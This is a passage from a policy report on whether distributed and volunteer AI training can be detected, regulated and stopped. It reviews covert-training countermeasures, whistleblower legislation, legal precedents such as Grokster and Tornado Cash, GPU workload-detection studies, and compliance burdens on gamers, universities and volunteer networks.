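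### Starting from an open model

A network that improves an existing open model avoids most of these difficulties. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model writes many answers to each problem and a program scores them. Training then makes the better answers more likely. Most of the machines only write answers, so they do not need to exchange corrections with each other. They download the latest weights from time to time and send back text. A long answer takes perhaps 100 kilobytes, whereas a full set of 32-bit corrections for a model with 32 billion parameters takes 128 gigabytes.

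The machines can usually work from a copy of the model that is two to five steps out of date, so they can keep generating answers while they wait for new weights.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, its reinforcement-learning run on QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI calls it the largest decentralised run of its kind, with more than 800 nodes. The machines that generated answers did four times as much computation as those that updated the weights, so about 80 per cent of the work suited computers with slow connections between them.

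Memory is still an obstacle for gaming cards. QwQ-32B takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so the owner of a gaming card would have to compress the model or split it across several machines. In BigScience's volunteer network, *Petals*, a user loads part of a large model and relies on other people's computers for the rest. BigScience advertises that people with a consumer GPU can use Petals to fine-tune models as large as the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is far bigger than anything a volunteer network has pretrained.

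Companies with their own clusters may still prefer to use them. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a larger model, on a centralised cluster. But a group that cannot get a cluster, or does not want a cloud company to know what it is doing, could do much of the training on scattered machines.

Post-training an existing model on a volunteer network largely escapes rules aimed at pretraining. If a network post-trained DeepSeek-V3 with as much computation as the Pluralis-8B run used, it would add less than 1 per cent to the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used. The result could still be much more capable than Covenant-72B, because DeepSeek had already done the pretraining, which takes the most computation. Even the post-training limit in MIRI's draft treaty is about four times what this run would use.

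The most capable model a volunteer network can offer depends mainly on which weights other developers have published. As the best open models improve, networks can build on them without adding computing power of their own. A government worried about this would have more influence over the few companies that decide whether to release those weights than over thousands of GPU owners, though restricting releases would also affect researchers and businesses that use open models for ordinary work.

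## Whether distributed training can be detected and stopped

An open volunteer network is easy to find because it recruits in public and usually publishes its progress, but it may be hard for a government to stop. A covert run by one well-funded organisation is hard to find, but once investigators find it, they know whom to prosecute and which equipment to seize. The Pluralis and Covenant AI runs are poor evidence of whether a run can be kept secret, because both projects recruited openly.

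### Covert training by one organisation

In Rahman's simulation, a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using hardware below the registration limits, but the cost rises steeply with the size of the training run.

This finding rests on a long extrapolation. Rahman fitted his main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest real run he could check them against was Covenant-72B, which did better than some of his assumptions implied. He considers the general conclusion robust but the precise figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. He also assumes that the developer has enough good training text and can train for up to two years without getting caught, and both assumptions make evasion look easier.

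Rahman compares six countermeasures:

| Measure | Effect on non-state groups | Effect on states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
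| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are one author's judgements, not measurements. He simulated the effect of the memory limit, but nobody has tried any of these measures against a real covert training run.

He ranks a chip registry highly because dispersed training is inefficient, so a developer needs more chips, and these are difficult to collect if the authorities know where most chips are. It would also be a warning sign if many chips stopped reporting their location at the same time.

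Rahman cites the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear sites under the New START treaty. The treaty allowed at most 18 a year, and the inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so his figure of 18 a year from 2011 to 2022 is too high. The inspections show that rivals can accept regular visits, but the inspectors went to sites that each country had declared, which is much easier than searching for a secret one.

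Rahman rates the effect of bandwidth caps on non-state groups as high in a table, but says in the text that caps would likely be ineffective because there are too many broadband customers to check. The high rating makes sense only if a government could enforce the cap on everyone. Such a cap would have to hold household connections far below today's speeds, which would be deeply unpopular.

Monitoring internet traffic would be less disruptive but would reveal little. Most traffic is encrypted, so an internet provider can see how much data a customer sends and where it goes, but not what it contains. Low-communication training does not need to send unusual amounts of data. Rahman wants more research but expects evasion to be easier than detection. Kryś and colleagues are slightly more hopeful about rented computing power, where the amount of data exchanged and the addresses involved might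 reveal a training run split into parts, if cloud companies shared what they saw.

Cloud companies can also look for AI training by measuring activity on their own machines. Ansari describes software that identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power, network and processor use. The people running those jobs were not trying to hide them, and nobody has systematically tested the software on people who were. Its accuracy also falls when a developer splits a training run among several cloud companies.

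A test for detecting PCs used in a prohibited training run would have to be far more than 95 per cent accurate to justify searching homes. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million gaming PCs were taking part, and the test was 95 per cent accurate for both participating and non-participating PCs. It would flag 9,500 participating PCs and about 500,000 others, so over 98 per cent of the owners under suspicion would be innocent.

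Electricity records also may not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. That is easy to notice in a single building, but a climate or protein simulation can use just as much. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

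### Rewards for whistleblowers

Since investigators can learn so little about machines from the outside, they may learn more from the people who install and maintain them. A government could offer rewards to encourage these people to come forward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill in the US Congress, would do this for people who report violations of US export controls, such as smuggling AI chips to China.

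congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) gives the text that the Senate passed. People could report a violation through a secure website or anonymously, for example through a lawyer. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to investigate if it was. If the information led to a fine, Commerce could pay the whistleblower between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collected. A $20 million fine, paid in full, could therefore produce a reward of $2 million to $6 million.

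To receive an award, whistleblowers would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury, and Commerce could require them to reveal their identities. Employees who lost their jobs for reporting could sue for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. People who are not US citizens could also claim awards, which matters because chip smuggling crosses borders. The bill does not exclude people who took part in the violation, who may know the most about it, but it gives them no immunity from prosecution. Compliance staff and internal auditors generally could not claim an award unless they had first reported the problem within the company and waited 120 days.

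The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate passed it without opposition on 20 May, according to Senator Mark Warner's office in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* then lists it as "held at the desk", meaning the House had received it but not sent it to a committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to wtfvote.us, but the full House does not seem to have voted on it since. Eastland reports that congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but this bill is not one of them.

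Even if the act passed, it would cover exports, not training. An engineer in Texas who reported that her employer was secretly training a prohibited model on lawfully bought chips would receive nothing. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training. Like the chip bill, it is modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission scheme that also pays 10 to 30 per cent and has helped recover billions of dollars.

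Such a programme would work best against a covert training run by a company, which can pay a fine large enough to fund a reward. It would do less against a foreign government, whose employees might risk prison by talking and whose project would never pay a fine to an American agency. It would also add little against volunteers, who could rarely pay a fine that large.

### Why chips already in use limit hardware controls

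Location checks and permits depend on features that many existing GPUs lack, such as a protected secret key, a counter or clock that the owner cannot reset, and firmware (the chip's built-in control software) that rejects versions the manufacturer has not signed. A software update cannot add these protections if the hardware has no secure place to run it, because the owner could refuse or undo the update.

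Rahman therefore expects a gap that lasts as long as today's chips remain useful, which can be a long time for consumer cards. The RTX 3090, a gaming card Nvidia released in 2020, has 24 gigabytes of memory, which was still enough to meet the minimum for Pluralis' Agora run six years later. If manufacturers put controls in every new card from 2030, RTX 4090s and 5090s sold earlier could still be training models in the mid-2030s. Enough chips could have controls by 2032 to 2034, according to the forecast, but many older chips without them would still work.

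Old cards will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power as some fail and newer ones get faster. But better algorithms will let the remaining cards do more. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 81 over four years. Even if half the cards in a pool had failed by then, the rest could match what a pool about 40 times the original size could have done at the start.

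A registry can include old chips, since an inspector can record a serial number whatever firmware the chip runs. However, the authorities would first have to find the chips, then keep checking them in person because the chips could not report their location. Finding and checking chips this way is practical for large data centres but not for millions of gaming PCs.

### Whom a state could reach in an open network

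A government can identify an open network from the network's website, so the difficulty is deciding whom to order to stop. The coordinator is the obvious choice when there is one, and much of the field still depends on people a regulator could contact. All the funding that Kryś and colleagues count for decentralised training went to six companies. Besides Nous Research and Pluralis, these are Gensyn, which raised $43 million, Prime Intellect and Flower Labs, with $20 million each, and Berkeley Compute, with $5 million. If a law prohibited a run, a court could order the company behind it to stop and forbid investors to fund it.

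Networks also use other companies' services. Contributors may download the software from a code host such as GitHub, and Psyche's participants save copies of their model to Hugging Face. Removing those files would make recruiting harder, but existing members could publish their copies elsewhere. Ordering Cloudflare to stop serving the Covenant AI run would have disrupted it more directly, because peers exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage in every round. They might have found another storage company, but probably with some delay.

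If the large exchanges stopped trading a network's token, contributors paid in that token would find it harder to turn their earnings into money for electricity or rented GPUs. The price of Bittensor's token fell by 15 per cent when Covenant AI left the network, so a ban by a major government could presumably cut the rewards quickly. A ban would have much less effect on people who take part out of interest.

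Finally, a government could pursue the contributors. Pluralis admitted only 208 internet addresses to the Agora run, few enough for a country's police to visit every contributor living there. This would be much harder with a network of hundreds of thousands of members, like Folding@home at its peak.

### The Grokster ruling on file-sharing

When people began sharing copyrighted files, the music and film industries pursued both the promoters of file sharing and its users. The companies Grokster and StreamCast gave away software for swapping files directly between home computers. Unlike Napster, an earlier service that the courts had effectively shut down, they kept no central list of files. A trial judge found that people could keep sharing files with little interruption even if both companies closed, and two lower courts ruled that the companies were not responsible for what users did.

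In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned that result. It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use to infringe copyright is liable for the resulting infringement. There was strong evidence of intent: the companies had courted Napster's former users, had not tried to filter out copyrighted files, and earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The Court did not make companies liable merely for selling a product that some customers misuse.

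A similar rule for AI would let a government act against a group that promoted its software as a way to train prohibited models, even if the group could not stop the training. It would spare developers of general-purpose machine-learning software. But *Grokster* is a copyright case, so a legislature would first have to make the training illegal, and would probably have to put the rule on promoters in the same law.

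Grokster shut down later in 2005 and agreed to pay $50 million. File-sharing moved to other networks such as BitTorrent, which had no single company behind it. Record companies took legal action against roughly 35,000 people before giving up mass lawsuits in 2008, but file-sharing continued.

Distributed training is easier to disrupt than file-sharing because a half-trained model may be worth little, while a copied song stays useful to its owner even if everyone else leaves the network. If a prosecution scared off the participants who supplied half of a network's computing power, the run would take at least twice as long, and it might stop altogether if too few machines remained to hold the model.

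### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes cryptocurrency from many users, which makes payments hard to trace. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. GitHub removed the code and suspended several developers' accounts, but restored access the following month after the Treasury clarified that Americans could still publish and study the code. The programs kept running after the sanctions, but deposits fell by 68 per cent in the first month, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency.

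The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on 26 November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The law behind the sanctions lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. As Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* explains, the court held that programs nobody can change are not the property of a foreign person or organisation. The lower court had compared Tornado Cash to a vending machine, which also works without anyone operating it. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the appeals court answered that a vending machine has an owner, while even the developers of Tornado Cash could no longer alter, delete or restrict these programs.

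The U.S. Department of the Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. The Treasury said it did so at its own discretion and did not concede that the ruling required it. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports that the plaintiffs accused the government of trying to avoid a final judgment so that it could reimpose the sanctions.

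Psyche, which coordinates training through a program on the Solana blockchain, could raise the same issue. If Nous Research or anyone else can still change that program, the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would not protect it. If nobody can, sanctions on the program might fail under current law, though Congress could change it. Even then, the program needs GPUs to train a model, and GPUs are clearly property with owners.

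The court's ruling also did not protect the people who built Tornado Cash. The Treasury kept one founder on its sanctions list. In 2025 a jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that he asked the following year to be acquitted on all counts. His lawyers argued that maintaining a lawful tool does not make him responsible for criminals who also use it. Prosecutors replied that he had helped the money launderers and profited from them, and asked for a retrial in October 2026 on the undecided charges.

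Courts can more easily deal with a service that somebody clearly runs. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated Bitcoin Fog, another cryptocurrency mixer. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court addressed whether prosecutors had brought the case in the right place and whether the forensic evidence linking him to the service was reliable. The developers of a training network would resemble Sterlingov if they controlled the training run, and would be closer to Storm if they only wrote and updated the software.

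### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China went further and acted against the owners of the machines. In May 2021 its government called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and over the following weeks provinces ordered mines to close. National authorities formally banned mining in September.

China's share of the computing power used for Bitcoin mining fell from about 46 per cent in April 2021 to zero in July and August, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. It was back at 22 per cent in September and still about 21 per cent in January 2022. The centre concluded that a substantial underground industry had formed.

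These figures are approximate because Cambridge estimated miners' locations from internet addresses supplied by some of the mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings). Some miners probably hid their locations, so China's true share may never have reached zero, and the sudden rebound in September may partly reflect miners who stopped hiding. The data still suggest that the ban cut China's share by more than half, but that a powerful government could not end mining even though it uses a great deal of electricity.

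Much of the mining moved abroad. The United States' share rose from about 17 per cent in April 2021 to 38 per cent in January 2022, and Bitcoin's total computing power, which had fallen by about half, recovered by the end of 2021. This shift was acceptable to a government that mainly wanted to reduce speculation and electricity use at home, but a similar shift in AI training would be a failure for a government trying to prevent a dangerous model, because a model trained in another country could do the same harm.

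Volunteers would probably be easier to deter than Bitcoin miners. Specialised mining machines are almost worthless if their owners stop mining, so the owners had a strong reason to move them or keep mining in secret. The owner of a gaming card can obey a ban on training and still play games, and a volunteer who earns nothing has little reason to risk a fine. Companies that join a network to earn tokens are more like the miners, and could send their GPUs to a country that allows the training or rent others there.

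## What the controls would cost gamers, researchers and volunteers

Most of the proposed controls would place no burden on someone who owns a single gaming card. They would burden university groups and networks of home computers more, and how much more depends on how each rule defines a chip, a cluster or a training run.

The table applies four kinds of control to five cases. The FLOP column covers the European, Californian and New York laws and MIRI's draft treaty. The identity checks come from the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal, the location reports from Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act, and the cluster rule from the draft treaty. Only the European and Californian thresholds are in force so far.

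| Case | FLOP thresholds | Identity checks | Location reporting | Cluster registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer with one high-end card | No effect | None, unless the gamer rents the card out | None | None |
| University group with 8 to 64 GPUs | Treaty approval for longer runs | Only when it rents GPUs | Only for data-centre chips exported from the US | Depends on the type of GPU |
| Volunteer science project | No effect unless it trains a model | Probably none | None for gaming cards | Depends on whether the network is one cluster |
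| Marketplace with 60,000 gamers' GPUs | Duties fall on the customer who trains | Marketplace checks its customers | None for gaming cards | Depends on how many cards share a job |
| Open training run with 330 contributors | Treaty approval | Probably none | Only for exported data-centre cards | Required if the network is one cluster |

### Where a university or a volunteer project meets the rules

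At half its rated speed, one RTX 4090 would need almost four years to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which the draft treaty requires approval. A university group with eight H100s, running at 16 bits and half of peak speed, would reach it in about a month, and a group with 64 would take less than four days. For any run above that threshold, the group would have to show inspectors all its code and data. That could be difficult with hospital records, although the draft calls for logs of who sees the data and safeguards against copying.

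The draft's cluster limit is equivalent to 16 H100s, so a group with 64 would have to register and a group with eight would not. Scher and colleagues also want governments to avoid housing AI chips alongside other computers, because a mixed building is harder to monitor. Many university computing centres mix them, and Scher and colleagues accept that separating the machines may not be worth the inconvenience.

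The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which researchers train many versions of a model to find the best settings. Inspectors might therefore add up hundreds of small experiments that are each well below the limit. The definition also includes self-play, so the games that volunteers' GPUs play for Leela Chess Zero would probably count as training, even though the resulting program can only play chess. A protein simulation trains no model, so it would never reach a FLOP threshold, however large the project became.

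### How many gaming cards make a cluster

The draft sets its cluster limit at the speed of 16 H100s, or 15,824 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) at 16 bits. Nvidia gives two 16-bit speeds for its gaming cards. An RTX 4090 reaches about 165 TFLOP/s when it keeps its running totals at 32 bits, as training usually does, and 330 when it keeps them at 16 bits. The newer RTX 5090 reaches about 210 and 419. An H100 is equally fast both ways. For the RTX 4090, the sums are:

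15,824 ÷ 165 ≈ 96 cards

15,824 ÷ 330 ≈ 48 cards

The draft doesn't specify which speed to use. Its scoring formula comes from the US export rules, where the RTX 4090's score reflects the higher speed, so 48 is probably the better reading. The draft also has a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which gives a third answer if the memory on gaming cards counts.

| Card | Memory | Cards to reach the speed limit, 32-bit totals | Cards to reach the speed limit, 16-bit totals | Cards to exceed the memory limit |
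|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 96 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 76 | 38 | 41 |

A university laboratory with 64 RTX 4090s would therefore be exempt under the most generous reading but would have to register under the other two. Under Rahman's version of the memory test, which leaves out gaming cards, whether the laboratory had to register would depend on which speed the inspectors used.

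These totals matter to people at home only if a network counts as one cluster. If inspectors counted each home separately, no ordinary gamer would come close to the limit. But the draft combines homes that work on a shared job, and they could also meet its separate test of 25 gigabits per second. The draft adds their connections together, so 126 homes with 200 megabits per second each would exceed that limit, even though a single home's internet is slower, as Scher and colleagues point out.

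The Agora run would have been a covered cluster if its machines were counted together. About 60 contributors were connected at any time, each with at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, for a total of at least 1,440 gigabytes. The network averaged about 7,500 TFLOP/s of useful work over 40 days. A data-centre cluster might achieve half its theoretical speed, and Agora was 63 per cent as efficient as such a cluster, so Agora's theoretical speed was probably around 24,000 TFLOP/s, well above the limit.

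Even if every home were exempt from registration, the run would still have needed approval. Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B both fell within the draft's monitored band of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, and only the shorter Pluralis-13B test fell below it.

A marketplace is harder to classify because many unrelated customers use its cards. The 60,000 cards that Tom's Hardware reports for Salad do not all run one workload. But a customer who ran a single job on 100 RTX 4090s might create a covered cluster for an afternoon, and governments could not track it with a register they update every 90 days.

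### Telling training from games, rendering and simulation

An inspector applying the rule on linked homes would have to find out what each GPU is doing, and Ansari notes that total power use is not enough to tell.

Better methods look for the repeating pattern of training, including the regular updates to the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200, a data-centre GPU, and found the update especially easy to recognise. Their software sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, but the non-AI recordings were of an idle GPU and 24 simple operations, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices. A real game mixes many such operations and changes from moment to moment.

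The best evidence on gaming hardware is from Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They tested nine GPU models, including three gaming models, and read nine built-in measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy over 30-second periods, and mistook other work for training 3.06 per cent of the time. A two-hour gaming session contains 240 such periods, so at that rate about seven would be mistaken for training.

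That rate may not hold for gamers, because Rahman and Tajdari tested no games or protein folding. Their 185 non-AI runs included 65 of scientific computing and 36 of rendering or video processing. The 3.06 per cent covers all work other than training, including chatbots, so the rate for rendering alone could be much higher or lower.

The software did better on undisguised work, classifying all of it correctly on each of the gaming cards after learning from the other eight GPU models. The 3.06 per cent comes from a larger set of runs that included training disguised as something else. Honest users may therefore face more false alarms because the software also has to detect disguised training. A regulator can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the software flags a computer, but would then miss more hidden training.

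Another remedy is to raise an alarm only after repeated suspicious readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) requires three out of five consecutive readings to look suspicious. If errors were independent, this rule would reduce a 3 per cent error rate to about 0.03 per cent. But a game that resembles training for half a minute may well resemble it for the next half-minute, in which case its players would keep triggering alarms.

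Kimpson's software learns from recordings of permitted work and flags anything that doesn't match. On a single H200 that was either idle or running a language model, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. When Kimpson left the idle state out of those recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the GPU was idle. A data centre with a few declared jobs can record all of them, but for home computers someone would have to record every game and rendering program, and perhaps repeat this after each update. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 60,000 cards running continuously would produce about 6,800 false alarms an hour.

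### Money, time and privacy

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that identity checks would take each provider 274 hours, plus 20 minutes per customer. A marketplace could manage that. But if every gamer on the marketplace also counted as a provider, and each owned one card, the 60,000 owners would together spend about 16 million hours on compliance, mostly repeating checks the marketplace had already done.

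The cost of tracking chips is less clear. The estimate of under $1 million for a worldwide location system covers the landmark servers but not the time owners would spend registering cards and answering false alarms. Rahman rates the burden a chip registry would place on other people as "low" but gives no cost figures. That rating is reasonable for data-centre chips, but a registry that followed private sales of gaming cards would be a much greater burden.

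Rahman and Tajdari consider their method good for privacy because the measurements reveal nothing about a model's weights or training data. But second-by-second readings from a home GPU would show when its owner was using the computer and probably when the owner was away. The readings would be worthless as evidence if the owner could fake them, so the chip would have to sign them and the owner could not be free to alter the monitoring software. Doctorow objects to this kind of control over a person's own computer.

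Detailed electrical recordings could expose more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover a model's weights and to reconstruct users' text. A university that let inspectors attach a probe to its GPUs might therefore put confidential work at risk. Recording less detail would presumably reduce that risk, and their method's accuracy fell only from about 97 to 95 per cent when they kept one in every 256 measurements. The method would still be impractical in homes, because someone has to install the probe and probably guard it.

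### Ways to reduce the burden

A simple way to protect gamers and volunteers is to apply the cluster limit to each home or laboratory separately. Officials would not need to know what anyone was running, and a protein-folding network would be exempt at any size. However, they would give up control over the hardware in networks like Agora, and a covert developer could use many small sites, as in Rahman's simulation. Exempting gaming cards, as Huizenga's amendment does, would be even simpler. That exemption makes sense in a law against chip smuggling, but it would leave a large gap in a limit on training. About six RTX 4090s match one H100 at the speed that matters for training, so a company could put 600 of them in a warehouse, the equivalent of about 100 H100s, without registering any.

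A rule could instead require a network's coordinator to register for all its members. Pluralis could have reported its model, its planned number of tokens and the total speed of its network, and the 330 contributors would have filed nothing. Pluralis already checked each machine's hardware before admitting it, so reporting would have added little work. A marketplace could report any customer whose job used more than a set number of cards, without giving the government a list of gamers.

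Under this approach, officials would no longer know where the machines were and would have to rely on the coordinator's figures, though they could check some of these by testing copies of the model during training. The draft treaty would need changing, because it requires inspectors to approve a run at "the training facility", and a network of homes has no such place. Inspectors might use the coordinator's servers instead. None of this would work for a network without a coordinator, which would have to be either exempted or banned.

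Scientific projects could have a faster route to approval. BOINC projects already sign the programs that volunteers run, so a regulator could examine a program once and approve that signed version for every volunteer. Nobody would have to guess from a GPU's power use whether it was folding proteins. But the regulator would have to either approve each update, which could delay urgent work such as the pandemic simulations, or trust the project not to add other kinds of work. A quick review could also miss AI training that a dishonest project had disguised as science.

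Lawmakers would have to decide who qualifies for this faster route. New York's exemption depends on the institution, which is easy to check but excludes volunteers such as those who train Leela Chess Zero. The exemption in the EU's AI Act depends on purpose instead, and covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. It would cover a volunteer project as well as a university, but a group that releases its model for general use may lose the exemption.

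The draft treaty's exceptions for safe work, such as medical technology, would help many university groups and some volunteer projects. However, even a fairly small model could be dangerous in biology, and Executive Order 14110 set a much lower threshold for that field. A fast route for medical research could speed up some of the projects that officials most wanted to examine.
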